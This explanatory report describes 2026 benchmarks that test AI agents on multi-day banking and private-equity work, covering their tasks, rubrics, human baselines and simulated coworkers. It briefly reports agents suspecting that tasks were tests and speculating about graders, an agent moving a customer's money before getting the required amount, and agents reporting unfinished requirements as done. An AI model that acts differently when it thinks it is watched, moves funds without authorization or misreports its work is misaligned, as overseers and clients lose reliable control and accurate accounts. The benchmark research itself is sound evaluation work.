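# Testing AI agents on multi-day investment-banking work: methods, scores and the gap to skilled humans

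## What work do these benchmarks test?

Investment banks advise companies that want to buy or sell a business, or to raise money by issuing shares or bonds. Private-equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. In both, senior people deal with clients and make the decisions, while junior analysts and associates prepare the spreadsheets, slides and memos behind those decisions. During 2026, several research groups built benchmarks from this junior work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different systems. These benchmarks test AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps using tools such as files, code and email. Each agent produces a deliverable, a finished product such as an Excel model or a slide deck, and graders score it.

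### From the request to the finished file

An assignment usually starts with a message from someone more senior. In one from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a managing director wants to pitch Raytheon's executives on buying General Dynamics, another defense company. The managing director asks the team for a pitch deck, and a vice president asks the analyst for one part of it, a spreadsheet that works out whether the purchase would raise or lower Raytheon's earnings per share. The vice president's instructions run to several hundred words. They set the price at 20% above General Dynamics' share price, with 60% paid in new Raytheon shares and 40% in cash. The vice president also wants three switches in the spreadsheet, one of which lets the reader choose whether Raytheon refinances General Dynamics' debt or takes it over. The analyst has to find both companies' accounts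 and build the rest of the spreadsheet.

Private-equity requests can be much terser. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a message of fewer than eighty words about a company it calls Corliss. The private-equity firm's investment committee, which approves purchases, meets that afternoon. The seller wants $50.5 million when the sale completes and another $3 million later if two parts go into production. The sender asks what that would cost the firm and what price should go to the committee. The message comes with eighteen files, including a ledger, a securities register, debt schedules for two comparable companies, four emails and an export of the team's chat.

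The message gives no method. An analyst would first reconcile last year's revenue and earnings across the files, then judge which customer programs will keep producing earnings, value the company against its peers, and work out how each version of the offer divides the money among the shareholders. The reference answer is a nine-sheet workbook. Hahn and colleagues point out that in this kind of work, the source an analyst picks at the start can affect the forecast, the amount the company can borrow, the valuation and the final recommendation.

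### The main products

Most assignments end in one of a handful of standard products. A discounted cash flow model (DCF) values a business by forecasting the cash it will generate and reducing each future amount to what it is worth today:

Value = CF₁/(1+r) + CF₂/(1+r)² + … + (CFₙ + TV)/(1+r)ⁿ

CF is each year's free cash flow, the cash left after costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate, r, is higher for riskier businesses. TV, the terminal value, is the value of all cash flows after the last forecast year. The result is sensitive to r. A business that will produce $100 million next year and 2% more each year after that is worth about $1.67 billion at a rate of 8% and $1.43 billion at 9%. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) warn of errors on this scale, where one percentage point moves a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

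A leveraged buyout (LBO) model shows whether a company bought largely with debt can cover the interest and repayments from its own cash, and what return is left for the investors who put up the rest of the price. In a task by Krumdick and colleagues on the games company Electronic Arts, the buyer pays $210 a share and takes on $18 billion of new loans in two layers, with spare cash paying off the first layer before the second. The calculation is circular because interest depends on the remaining debt, which depends on the cash left after interest, so the spreadsheet has to repeat the calculation until the figures settle.

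A merger model combines the accounts of two companies to calculate how the purchase changes the buyer's earnings per share. Suppose the buyer earns $100 million on 50 million shares, or $2.00 a share, and issues 20 million new shares to pay for a company that earns $30 million. The combined company earns $130 million on 70 million shares, or $1.86 a share. Bankers call a deal dilutive if it lowers the buyer's earnings per share and accretive if it raises them. Cost savings from the combination may make a dilutive deal accretive, so the model has to let a reader vary them.

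Trading comparables value a company by the prices investors pay for similar listed companies. If those companies trade at eight times their annual earnings, eight times the company's own earnings is the starting point for its value. Much of the skill is in choosing companies that really are similar. A pitchbook is the slide deck a bank uses to propose a deal to a client. Due diligence is the investigation of a company's records that a buyer carries out before committing to a deal, to find the important risks and explain how they affect the deal.

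### Why the formulas have to be live

A cut-down version of the Corliss valuation shows what a banker expects from a spreadsheet. It uses EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The figures come from the reference answer of Hahn and colleagues and are in millions of dollars, except for the multiple. The cell layout is simplified.

| Cell | Item | Contents | Value | B1 changed to 7.18 | Same change, but 65.7 typed into B3 |
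|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Sustainable EBITDA | typed input | 7.52 | 7.18 | 7.18 |
| B2 | Multiple at which peers trade | typed input | 8.735 | 8.735 | 8.735 |
| B3 | Value of the whole business | =B1*B2 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 65.7 |
| B4 | Net debt | typed input | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| B5 | Working-capital adjustment | typed input | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B6 | Value of the shares | =B3-B4+B5 | 53.9 | 50.9 | 53.9 |

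Suppose a senior colleague rejects the adjustments behind the 7.52 and replaces it with the plain reconciled figure for the year, 7.18. With live formulas, the value of the shares immediately drops by $3 million. If someone has typed 65.7 into B3, the sheet looks the same before the change but gives the wrong answer after it. That typed number is a hard-coded value, meaning a number where the model needs a formula. Inputs such as B1 do have to be typed. Bankers mark the difference by color, and the Electronic Arts task requires the usual code of blue for typed inputs and black for formulas. Under the grading rules of Krumdick and colleagues, a workbook containing only static values fails before the detailed scoring begins.

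Agents do produce such workbooks. One agent that Lau and colleagues tested was asked for a merger model of the software company Datadog buying its smaller peer PagerDuty. It did all the arithmetic in a separate program and pasted the results into Excel, so they would not have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price.

The value of the shares must also be updated on the slide and in the memo to the committee, because changing a number in Excel does not normally change the text in Word. Lau and colleagues found a pitchbook that listed a company's revenue for the past twelve months as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next, which would give a client who noticed it reason to doubt every other number in the deck.

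### The vocabulary of the tests

A language model needs other software to open a spreadsheet. This software, called the harness, supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and runs its steps. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model observes the current state, decides whether to call a tool, receives the tool's output, and repeats until it submits something. The record of those steps is the trajectory. The files that come with the assignment are called the data room, the term used in real deals for the records a seller opens to buyers.

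Nobody can grade a nine-sheet workbook against a single correct number, so experts write a rubric for each task, a list of criteria the work should meet. One criterion for a merger model in BankerToolBench requires the first year's cost savings to equal $40 million multiplied by 75%. Lau and colleagues give each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10 and mark it as pass or fail. The rubric score is the total weight of the criteria that pass, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If a rubric had three criteria, with weights of 10, 5 and 1, work that met the first and last would score 11 out of 16, or 69%.

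A pass rate is a harsher measure because it includes only tasks whose output as a whole clears a stated bar. If the bar is 80%, a deliverable that scores 69% adds nothing. Agents' behavior can vary between runs, so testers often run the same task several times. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three runs, and pass^3 is the share it solves in all three. "Client-ready" is a higher standard still, meaning that a senior banker could send the file out without further work.

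The judge is the person or language model that applies the rubric. A language model is far cheaper. An ordinary model judge reads text, while an agent judge can also open files and run code. This matters for spreadsheets because a formula and a typed number look the same once the sheet is converted to plain text. Some studies add a human baseline, which is the measured result of skilled people doing the same tasks under the same grading.

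### From questions to whole assignments

Tests of AI in finance began with much smaller tasks. For *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions, each about a single page of a company's earnings report. One question is how the number of Garmin shares vested changed between 2005 and 2006. The system has to find the total value of the shares in the text and the value per share in a table, divide the total by the value per share for each year, and subtract. The two results are about 470 (9,413/20.01) and about 870 (8,249/9.48), so the answer is a fall of about 400. This question was one of the harder ones because it needed three steps, while 59% of the questions needed only one.

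The next step was to make the model find the relevant page. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues introduced FinanceBench in *FINANCEBENCH* (2023). It has 10,231 questions on company filings, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022. *AgenticRAG* (2026), a paper on document search that reuses 150 of the questions, puts the average filing at about 143 pages. But each of those 150 questions concerns one document, and Islam and colleagues classed 28% of the questions they sorted by type as pure look-up. They intended the questions to serve as a "minimum performance standard".

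By 2025 the models being tested could use tools. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) gave them web search and access to EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, and put 537 questions to them, many of which draw on several documents. In one financial modeling question, the agent has to calculate, to the nearest billion, how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its annual EBITDA. A model judge then compares the response with the main points of an expert's answer. Agents improved quickly on this material. The best score was 47% in the original paper and had reached 64% by May 2026 on a later edition, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Financial modeling is still among the hardest categories in the successor, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which has 927 questions.

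FinQA's makers scored the sequence of calculations as well as the final number, because a model can hit the right answer by chance. Hahn and colleagues are therefore a little unfair to FinQA when they complain that older tests reward only a correct number. Wang and colleagues (June 2026) grade more of the work. In one of their 928 questions, an analyst wants to know whether the software company Dayforce overstates its adjusted operating profit by leaving out the cost of developing its software. The correct answer is yes, by $90.1 million. The rubric has 30 lines, and the judges read the agent's trajectory to see where each figure came from.

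None of these tests requires the agent to produce a file, such as a workbook or a slide deck. An agent can work out Amazon's spending power correctly and still be unable to build a workbook in which a colleague can change the borrowing limit. A test that expects one short answer also cannot detect two slides that disagree. The source material was often tidier than a real data room, too. Chen and colleagues left out pages with more than one table and tables with more than 20 rows, and a question about a single filing gives the agent no reason to weigh a finance chief's email against an older draft of the model. The question tests are still useful because they isolate reading and arithmetic, and an agent cannot value Boeing if it cannot find the company's costs in a filing. But they leave most of an analyst's assignment untested, and the benchmarks of 2026 were designed to cover the rest.

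### What "multi-day" means

Benchmark makers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. The agent's own running time is usually far shorter. Bigeard and colleagues' experts averaged 16.8 minutes per question, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 3.1. On ten of the modeling tasks in FrontierFinance, finance professionals worked for an average of 18.3 hours, GPT-5.4 for 0.97 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 for 0.71. (A different benchmark with the same name, *FrontierFinance* (2026), came out in August.) Human hours show how much work an agent would save a person if its output were good enough, but they are a poor guide to how hard the task is for a machine.

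Completion times are also a rough measure. Before the FrontierFinance experiment, a finance professional estimated that the average task would take 12.5 hours, about a third less than people needed. Actual times ranged from 6.5 to 35 hours. Krumdick and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the rubric, which forced people away from their normal way of working. They also asked participants to work without their usual plug-ins, so an analyst at a bank, with add-ins and templates, would probably be faster. The two lender models, which test whether a company can repay its debts, took only 6.5 and 7.5 hours because people built them after the buyout models and could reuse much of the logic.

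The label "multi-day" fits some of these benchmarks better than others. DeepFinance tasks take a professional 27.1 hours on average, which is more than three working days. BankerToolBench tasks take five hours on average, and only the longest, at 21 hours, extend into a third day.

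## How is a multi-day finance assignment turned into a test?

A benchmark maker needs an assignment, the files and tools to do it, a good answer for comparison, and some evidence that a person can complete it. Four groups have built such benchmarks in different ways. Handshake AI made BankerToolBench and Mercor made APEX-Agents, and both companies hired the experts through their own talent networks. Kensho Technologies and the financial-data company S&P Global made FrontierFinance. Julius Research, a San Francisco group, published DeepFinance in November 2026. Kensho's benchmark is unrelated to the *FrontierFinance* that the company Samaya AI released in August, whose 220 queries require written investment research rather than financial models.

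| | BankerToolBench | APEX-Agents (banking tasks) | FrontierFinance (Kensho) | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 160 | 25 | 21 |
| Origin of the assignments | Authors' past jobs, rebuilt from public data | Projects that experts role-played | Public companies and announced deals | Real records, anonymized |
| Files supplied | Spreadsheets, often with PDFs | 172 per project on average | None | 19 per task on average |
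| Tools | Market data, company filings, logos | Nine office applications | A desktop with a browser and office software | The harness each model usually runs in |
| Web access | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent hands in | Files, including a workbook in 86% of tasks | A message in 83% of tasks, a file in 17% | A workbook, plus slides for buyouts | A deliverable such as a workbook |
| Estimated human hours | None given | 1.36 | 12.5 | 27.1, basis not stated |
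| Measured human hours | 5 | 1.37, on 96 tasks from three professions | 18.3, on ten tasks | None given |

### Where the assignments come from

Lau and colleagues asked bankers to reconstruct jobs they had already done. Of the 502 bankers in the project, 172 worked on the tasks, and the rest answered surveys or gave interviews about which kinds of work to include. The 172 had at least two years of experience, with an average of 3.4. Each had to pass a test of banking knowledge and spend a day learning to write rubrics. For each task, a banker picked a past assignment, wrote a request close to the one a senior colleague had originally sent, and did the work with the tools the agent would have. The researchers also ran an agent on the same request, and the banker compared its output with their own before writing the rubric.

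The bankers put in more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 for each of the 100 published tasks, although some of that time went into drafts that were left out of the benchmark. Eighteen of the tasks are DCFs, fifteen are buyout or credit models, ten are trading comparables, eight are pitchbooks and six are merger models. Bankers cannot hand over a former client's internal accounts, so all the material is public and comes from company filings, historical share prices and published deal information.

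To build the test described in *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers carry out whole projects over five to ten days. Each team was given a scenario, and each person had a role, such as partner or analyst. One expert played the customer. The others emailed and messaged each other, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, add that the teams worked in Google Workspace and that the file-storage company Box helped design realistic folders. The files and messages a team left behind make up what Vidgen and colleagues call a world. There are 33 worlds, ten of them in banking. Two-thirds of the 33 involve only invented organizations.

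Experts then wrote tasks that an agent could complete from the contents of one world, with an average of sixteen tasks per banking world. These tasks are far smaller than the projects behind them. The experts estimated that the average banking task would take a professional 1.36 hours. Only 27 of the 160 banking tasks require the agent to create or edit a file, and the rest require a message. Vidgen and colleagues print one example, chosen for its brevity, in which the agent has to report the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer-health company Kenvue to two decimal places, using the share price from a DCF model in the files and the earnings per share from the annual accounts.

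In other tasks, a single number can take much more work. Vidgen and colleagues point out that an agent may have to respect many constraints and update a long series of intermediate values to calculate one revised EBITDA figure. This is a reasonable defense of short answers, and 46 of the banking tasks are sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes when its inputs change. But in the Kenvue task, the agent works from a model that someone else built. The five to ten days went into producing the files, and the agent doesn't have to do that work.

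In Kensho's *FrontierFinance*, the agent starts with an empty workbook. The benchmark has 25 tasks, five for each of five kinds of financial model: DCF, buyout, merger, lender and three-statement. A three-statement model forecasts a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow together, so that a change in one carries through to the others. A former investment banker and an AI data expert designed the tasks, spending about 27.5 hours on each kind of model. The five tasks of each kind cover different companies or deals, such as Cisco's purchase of the software company Splunk, but share one rubric design. The benchmark is therefore closer to five assignments repeated for different companies than to 25 unrelated ones.

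Hahn and colleagues used real data and removed the identifying details. Private-equity and investment-banking professionals, from firms such as J.P. Morgan, UBS and Evercore, wrote and reviewed the tasks. These cover valuation, due diligence, financial modeling and underwriting (working out on what terms to lend or invest). One task is about how much a company can borrow, and another is about the royalties on a drug. AI Engineer's *Halluminate*, a profile of a start-up of that name, describes a benchmark with a similar origin, made of 88 due-diligence problems from anonymized private transactions.

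The source material for a test affects which mistakes an agent can make. Public filings have gaps, delays and awkward measures, such as adjusted earnings that differ from the official figure, and Lau and colleagues kept these quirks. But filings don't include half-finished spreadsheets from colleagues or emails that contradict the ledger. Role-play and anonymized deal records can both provide such material.

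### How much the request settles

Many requests in BankerToolBench and FrontierFinance are long because they specify the product in detail. In the Raytheon task, the vice president dictates the title in row 2, the order of the sections and the number of decimal places. Lau and colleagues say their requests contain slightly more instruction on conventions than a junior banker would normally get. The added detail makes the output easier to grade, because two good analysts might otherwise arrange the same model quite differently.

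Another task is a DCF valuation of Uber. The request fixes the discount rate at 12% and the terminal value at 15 times EBITDA, and gives the share price on the valuation date, $81.26. It also calls for revenue by service and by region, a breakdown of costs, and two sensitivity tables, all on one sheet. The analyst still has to forecast seven years of revenue and costs, and the valuation depends heavily on that forecast.

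The Electronic Arts request in FrontierFinance runs to about a thousand words. It sets the interest rate on each loan, the fees and the minimum cash balance. The last quarter of the company's financial year had not been reported when the task was written, so the request also gives a rule for estimating it. The analyst averages the growth rates from the third to the fourth quarter in the two previous years and applies the result to the current year's third quarter. The request leaves the five-year forecast to the analyst, who must write down a reason for every projected line. The analyst must then write a slide memo that leads the investment committee to a decision on whether to make a binding offer.

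DeepFinance requests average 240 words, which Hahn and colleagues consider realistic for a complete assignment. The analyst has to look in the data room for much of what the other two benchmarks put in the request, including the rules for valuing the company.

### Inside the Corliss data room

The 77-word Corliss request calls for a price for the investment committee, a breakdown of how the money divides among the shareholders, and an explanation of how the analyst reached the numbers. Eleven of the 18 files are Word documents. They include the ledger, the securities register, the debt schedules, a pack from Corliss's management, signed agreements, the accounting policy and a pricing framework with rules for the valuation. Others cover the rights attached to the shares and the terms of the sale. The two small spreadsheets are a template for the committee's price check and an earlier working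 file. The emails and the chat export are only about one kilobyte each.

The analyst first has to correct the revenue booked in the ledger for last year. The rubric requires a line-by-line reconciliation from the booked figure to $42.88 million, with the record that supports each change. One email is about an invoice, and another is about the dates of an entry in the fourth-quarter register. Details like these can determine whether a sale counts toward the year's revenue.

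One of the comparable companies, Ellery Motion, has a financial year that ends in March, so its annual earnings do not cover the period the analyst needs. To get earnings for calendar year 2025, the analyst has to take the year to March 2025, subtract the nine months to December 2024, and add the nine months to December 2025. Any debt figures copied from the earlier working file could be out of date, because its file name is dated January 6, 2026, three days before the date on the two debt schedules.

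The two parts that would trigger the seller's later payment are both called Quarrie in the request. The analyst has to decide whether to include earnings from those parts in the valuation. The pricing framework requires at least an 80% chance of production. Both parts depend on the same approval, which has a 95% chance, and each must then pass its own trial, which has a 90% chance. The probability that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, so the reference answer leaves them out. An analyst who assessed the parts separately would get 85.5% for each and might include them both.

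Some of the information in the task should not change the price. A $56 million figure attributed to someone called Owen could be mistaken for the most the buyer may pay, but under the rubric the limit is the calculated value of the shares. The task also includes an email about warranty costs, which should not be deducted.

The request mentions only the signing, probably at the end of January, so the completion date is easy to overlook. Under the terms of the sale, the buyer can choose when to complete. The Hale group of shareholders must receive $18.5 million in cash on that day, and the date affects how the sale price is divided. If the buyer waits until April 1, after the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, the price needed to pay the group falls from $52.058 million to $50.803 million. Under the seller's proposal, the buyer would have to pay $50.603 million up front even with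 completion in April, so the seller's own figure of $50.5 million is slightly too low.

In the reference workbook, the recommended deal is $50.803 million in cash on April 1, with no later payment for the Quarrie parts. The workbook's nine sheets include the inputs, the assumptions, audit checks, the price check for the committee, a comparison of the deal structures, and a waterfall, which shows how much of the price each group of shareholders gets and in what order.

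The rubric accepts only a recommended price between $50.80 million and $50.81 million. The range can be this narrow only because the pricing framework and the share rights remove most of the disagreement that a real investment committee could have about a valuation. So the task mainly tests whether an agent can find the rules, work out which records they apply to, and carry the result through to the end. It is a much weaker test of whether an agent could choose a sensible price for a business without such rules.

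### The tools and the open web

In BankerToolBench, agents work on an isolated computer with Python and LibreOffice, a free office suite. They have a database of share prices, accounts and analysts' estimates for about 690 US companies, a tool for retrieving filings, and a collection of company logos for slides. Lau and colleagues tie each task to a past date and supply only information available by then.

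One of the Python libraries for making workbooks can write formulas but cannot calculate them. An agent that uses it to write a formula and then reads back the value will usually find nothing, unless LibreOffice has recalculated the file in between. A person working in Excel would never have this problem. Lau and colleagues explain it in the instructions that every agent receives, along with the commands for recalculating.

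APEX-Agents has a larger set of tools. Every world has 63 tools for mail, chat, a calendar, documents, spreadsheets and other applications. Two banking worlds have another 187 for market data and company filings. Describing all of them would take up much of the model's working memory, so the agent starts with only a few, for planning and finding the others. Vidgen and colleagues stop any run that goes past 250 steps, because by then the agent is usually repeating itself. The agent can read the project team's messages to each other but cannot ask the team anything, and its instructions rule out asking for clarification.

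Agents in FrontierFinance receive no files. They have to find the filings themselves, at least three for a lender model and at least six for a merger, buyout or DCF model. They can type commands and operate a desktop by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.4 used the desktop mostly to search for information, Claude Opus 4.6 used it to look over its spreadsheets before submitting them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never used it.

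Hahn and colleagues run each model in the harness where people are most likely to use it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. They leave web search on and turn off only the tool for asking the user a question. They see no need to block the web to prevent cheating, because the reference answer and the rubric are stored in a separate environment that the agent cannot reach. Vidgen and colleagues switch web search off for a different reason, which this separation does not address. The web changes from month to month, and they want later runs to be comparable with earlier ones. These changes matter less for Corliss, where nearly everything an analyst needs is in the data room.

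### Checking the tasks

At least four bankers worked on every BankerToolBench task. One wrote the request, the model answer and the rubric. An experienced banker then reviewed everything and sent back comments, and the two repeated this until both were satisfied. Two more bankers voted to accept or reject the task, and a single rejection sent it back. The reviewers checked that the request was realistic, that the files and tools were sufficient, and that the rubric did not penalize trivial details. Before each human review, a language model screened the material, for example for duplicate criteria.

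Reviewers who only read a task can miss faults that show up only when someone does the work. After several rounds of review, Vidgen and colleagues gave 96 of their tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, to experts who had neither written nor reviewed them. The experts did the tasks from scratch and found a minor problem in the request, the rubric or the data in 10% of them. Vidgen and colleagues corrected these problems and applied the same fixes to the rest of the benchmark. In BankerToolBench, the person who writes each task also completes it during construction, and already knows what the request is supposed to mean.

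Kensho's team had finance professionals review all 25 of its tasks, and outsiders later completed ten of them. For DeepFinance, Hahn and colleagues had both AI agents and human experts check that the files contained enough information, that the evidence supported the reference answer, and that the rubric would accept other valid solutions. When someone disputed a grade, they checked the source files and the agent's trajectory to find out whether the agent or the test was at fault.

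While writing the tasks for APEX-Agents, the experts could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro responded and revise the tasks accordingly. This helps keep out tasks that are too easy, but it also means the benchmark is partly a collection of tasks that those models did poorly on. Those models' low scores are therefore not a neutral estimate of how often they would fail at a banker's ordinary requests.

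### How long the tasks take people

The four averages for human time come from different kinds of evidence. BankerToolBench's five-hour average was measured on bankers who did the tasks. But they were reconstructing assignments from their own careers, so a banker new to the assignment would probably need longer.

FrontierFinance includes measurements from volunteers with two to five years of experience who had never seen the tasks. They worked from the same request and rubric as the agents and completed two tasks of each kind.

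| Kind of model | Estimated hours | Measured hours on the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three-statement | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
| Buyout | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 17 and 20 |
| DCF | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |
| Lender | 10–12 | 6.5 and 7.5 |

The two three-statement models took 70 of the 183 hours, which raised the average to 18.3 hours a task. Without them, the average is 14.1 hours, not far above the original estimate of 12.5. Krumdick and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as taking more than 18 hours a task, but nobody timed the other fifteen tasks. Each kind of model makes up a fifth of both the timed sample and the benchmark, so the figure is a fair projection, but it rests on only two tasks of each kind.

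In APEX-Agents, experts predicted that the 96 tasks outsiders completed would take 1.70 hours on average, but they took 1.37, so the estimates were 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues report an overestimate of 33% because they compare the measured time with the average estimate for all 480 tasks, which was 1.82 hours. If the banking estimates are also 24% too high, the average banking task takes about 1.1 hours.

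Hahn and colleagues do not explain where DeepFinance's average of 27.1 hours comes from. They write that the tasks "would take" a professional between 20 and 30 hours, which suggests the figure is an estimate. Professionals' estimates were too low in FrontierFinance and too high in APEX-Agents, so there is no obvious way to correct this one. Even if the true figure were a third lower, the average task would still take about 18 hours, more than two ordinary working days.

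Long tasks are expensive to write and check, so benchmarks made of them tend to be small. Going by the published averages, the 21 DeepFinance tasks contain about 570 hours of professional work, and the 100 BankerToolBench tasks about 500. Each DeepFinance task counts for almost 5% of an agent's overall score, compared with 1% for each BankerToolBench task, so a few data rooms that happen to suit one model could noticeably change its ranking.

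## How do tests add ambiguity, changing instructions and simulated coworkers?

Bank analysts rarely get everything they need in one message. Files disagree, and a number that was right in the morning can be wrong by the afternoon, but analysts can usually ask a colleague for help. Benchmarks reproduce these conditions to very different degrees. In DeepFinance and BankerToolBench, the difficulty comes from the files and the finished product. Much of the work on simulated coworkers and mid-task updates comes from tests of general office work, software development and commercial banking.

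### Four kinds of ambiguity

When a request doesn't specify a method, as in the Corliss message, the analyst has to choose one and defend it. The result is hard to grade because two competent analysts can choose different methods and arrive at different prices. The pricing framework in the Corliss data room and the fixed discount rate in the Uber request both avoid this problem.

Trained bankers follow unstated conventions, such as typing inputs in blue. An agent can't infer these conventions from the files if the files don't mention them. Lau and colleagues give their agent judge a document listing the frameworks and standards that bankers learn in training, so a deliverable can lose marks for breaking a rule that the request left out. The extra detail in their requests reduces this problem.

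*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) sets 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In one task, the agent's sources conflict over the size of a payment. A business customer has sold a truck that secured a loan, and a relationship manager tells the agent that a $48,000 wire has come in. The wire record shows $46,550, which matches the signed bill of sale after a $1,450 deduction for tires. The agent can resolve this without asking anyone, because the wire record and a signed document are stronger evidence than a colleague's message.

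The same task also lacks information that no document supplies. Once the bank has paid off the truck loan ($33,953.34) and the interest due on Curtis's credit line ($2,490.75), $10,105.91 remains. Curtis wants to keep some of it for payroll and put the rest toward the credit line, but hasn't said how much. The agent has to ask, and not move the money until it gets an answer.

Sometimes a client doesn't know what to ask. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 tax assignments, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether October 2026 or January 2027 is the better time to sell it. Homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that both dates qualify, but it didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027,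 which she would need to know if the sale fell through.

Deliberately added ambiguity can also reveal that a task is a test. While developing Bank-World, Rupawalla planted an expired payroll instruction in an email, and one agent described the email as "likely planted" and raised the possibility that the task was a trap. In another task, an agent hesitated over a disputed invoice because the situation looked like an evaluation. Rupawalla removed the expired instruction and made the most conspicuous cues less obvious, but agents still speculated about the grader in both successful and failed runs.

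### Whether the agent may ask

Neither APEX-Agents nor DeepFinance lets the agent ask clarifying questions. This makes runs easier to compare, since every agent works from the same information and no second model has to play the person who answers. It also means the files must contain every necessary fact. Such tests can include unstated methods, conventions and conflicting sources, but they can't measure whether an agent would stop and ask for a number that only a client knows. An agent that would have asked a sensible question has to guess.

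The fixed files in APEX-Agents also simplify the work. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated company, points out that an APEX-Agents world has no dates and no separate views for different employees, so every task draws on the same material. A real analyst sees only some of the files, and their contents change from day to day.

Bank-World has tasks of both kinds. In 25 tasks, the agent gets one assignment and no further messages from the person who gave it, though it may still have to contact someone. In a refund task, for instance, the agent has to request a co-owner's missing instructions from another department. It passes that part by sending the request, whether or not a reply comes during the run.

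In the other 25 tasks, the agent works with Marcus, a simulated coworker run by a script and a language model. A model interprets the agent's message, a controller picks the fact or instruction to give in reply, and a model puts it into words. Marcus also approves or refuses payments through a queue, which the agent has to check before moving any money.

Grok 4.7 handled the missing payroll figure differently in two runs of the truck task. In both, it calculated that $10,105.91 was left. In one run, it asked Marcus for the payroll amount and held the money until he replied. Marcus relayed Curtis's figure of $6,000, and the agent put that amount in the business's operating account and the remaining $4,105.91 toward the credit line. In the other run, the agent noted that "Curtis did not give a Friday payroll dollar amount", put the whole sum in the operating account anyway, and offered to change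 it later.

Marcus then told the second agent to leave the money there, which was a flaw in the simulation. Rupawalla had instructed the model playing Marcus to get the $6,000 figure from Curtis only when the agent asked for it, and Marcus was not supposed to treat an existing payment as the customer's decision. The run still failed because the approval came after the money had moved. An agent that guesses exactly $6,000 without asking also fails under Rupawalla's rules.

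*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 software assignments in which the agent gets a brief handoff and has to collect the remaining requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a subject to the colleague responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often failed to follow up. *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulation of general office work, similarly lets an assistant ask its boss to clarify a request or consult colleagues.

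### What fuller instructions change

Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, tested whether vague requests caused most of the failures by writing twelve tasks in two versions each. The tasks are jobs for an assistant to a wealth manager, such as adding up a client's net worth or preparing a year-end summary. One version leaves more for the agent to work out, while the other is more specific about matters such as where the files are and how to lay out the output. Milsom ran the same agent on both and compared how many intermediate checks it passed, how many tasks it finished, how many steps it took and how much money it used.

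With the more specific version, agents generally passed more checks and finished more tasks, with modest changes in steps and cost. Milsom concludes that arithmetic limited the agents less than finding the right files, saving the output in the right place and delivering it. But twelve pairs of tasks is a small sample, the client data is synthetic, and most of the testing used one agent setup. Milsom's graders also check the location and layout of the output, so a brief that specifies them may improve the work or just tell the agent what will be graded, and the result doesn't separate the two effects.

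In Xuan's software experiment, the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that a correct code change should make pass, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Xuan then gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments completed did not change.

The missing requirements lowered these agents' partial-credit scores considerably, but supplying them was not enough to finish the job. Agents left work incomplete even after they had the requirements, and 31% of the requirements they reported as done failed their tests. The same could be true of financial models, where clearer instructions would help more with layout and conventions than with an error deep in the calculation. Xuan's figures come from code, though, and software that fails one test may be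 closer to usable or further from it than a pitchbook with one wrong number.

### From helpful colleagues to a workplace

Simulated colleagues began mainly as sources of information. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark, put agents in a small software company with its own code repository, shared documents, project tracker and chat. Language models played the colleagues, and an agent could message them for help or missing facts. The 175 tasks included some in finance, human resources and administration. According to Milsom, the best agent of the time, running on Claude 3.5, fully completed 24% of the tasks and scored about 34% with partial credit. Business, finance and administrative tasks were among the agents' worst.

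Those scores are two years old and are a poor guide to current models, but the design was still useful for later tests. Milsom built the wealth-management tasks on the same software, added a client database of the kind advisers use, and made the simulated colleagues more detailed. The tasks were still assistant-level work, with outputs that a program could check, such as a table with the correct totals or a message in the required format.

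*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated coworkers a larger role. Barres works at Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks covers one working day in a small organization, and together they span 60 occupations, including customer service, auditing and logistics. Language models play 482 coworkers with their own roles, authority and goals, some of which conflict with what the agent needs. The technical work is deliberately easy because the benchmark tests whether an agent knows what it may decide, promise or share when other people are involved.

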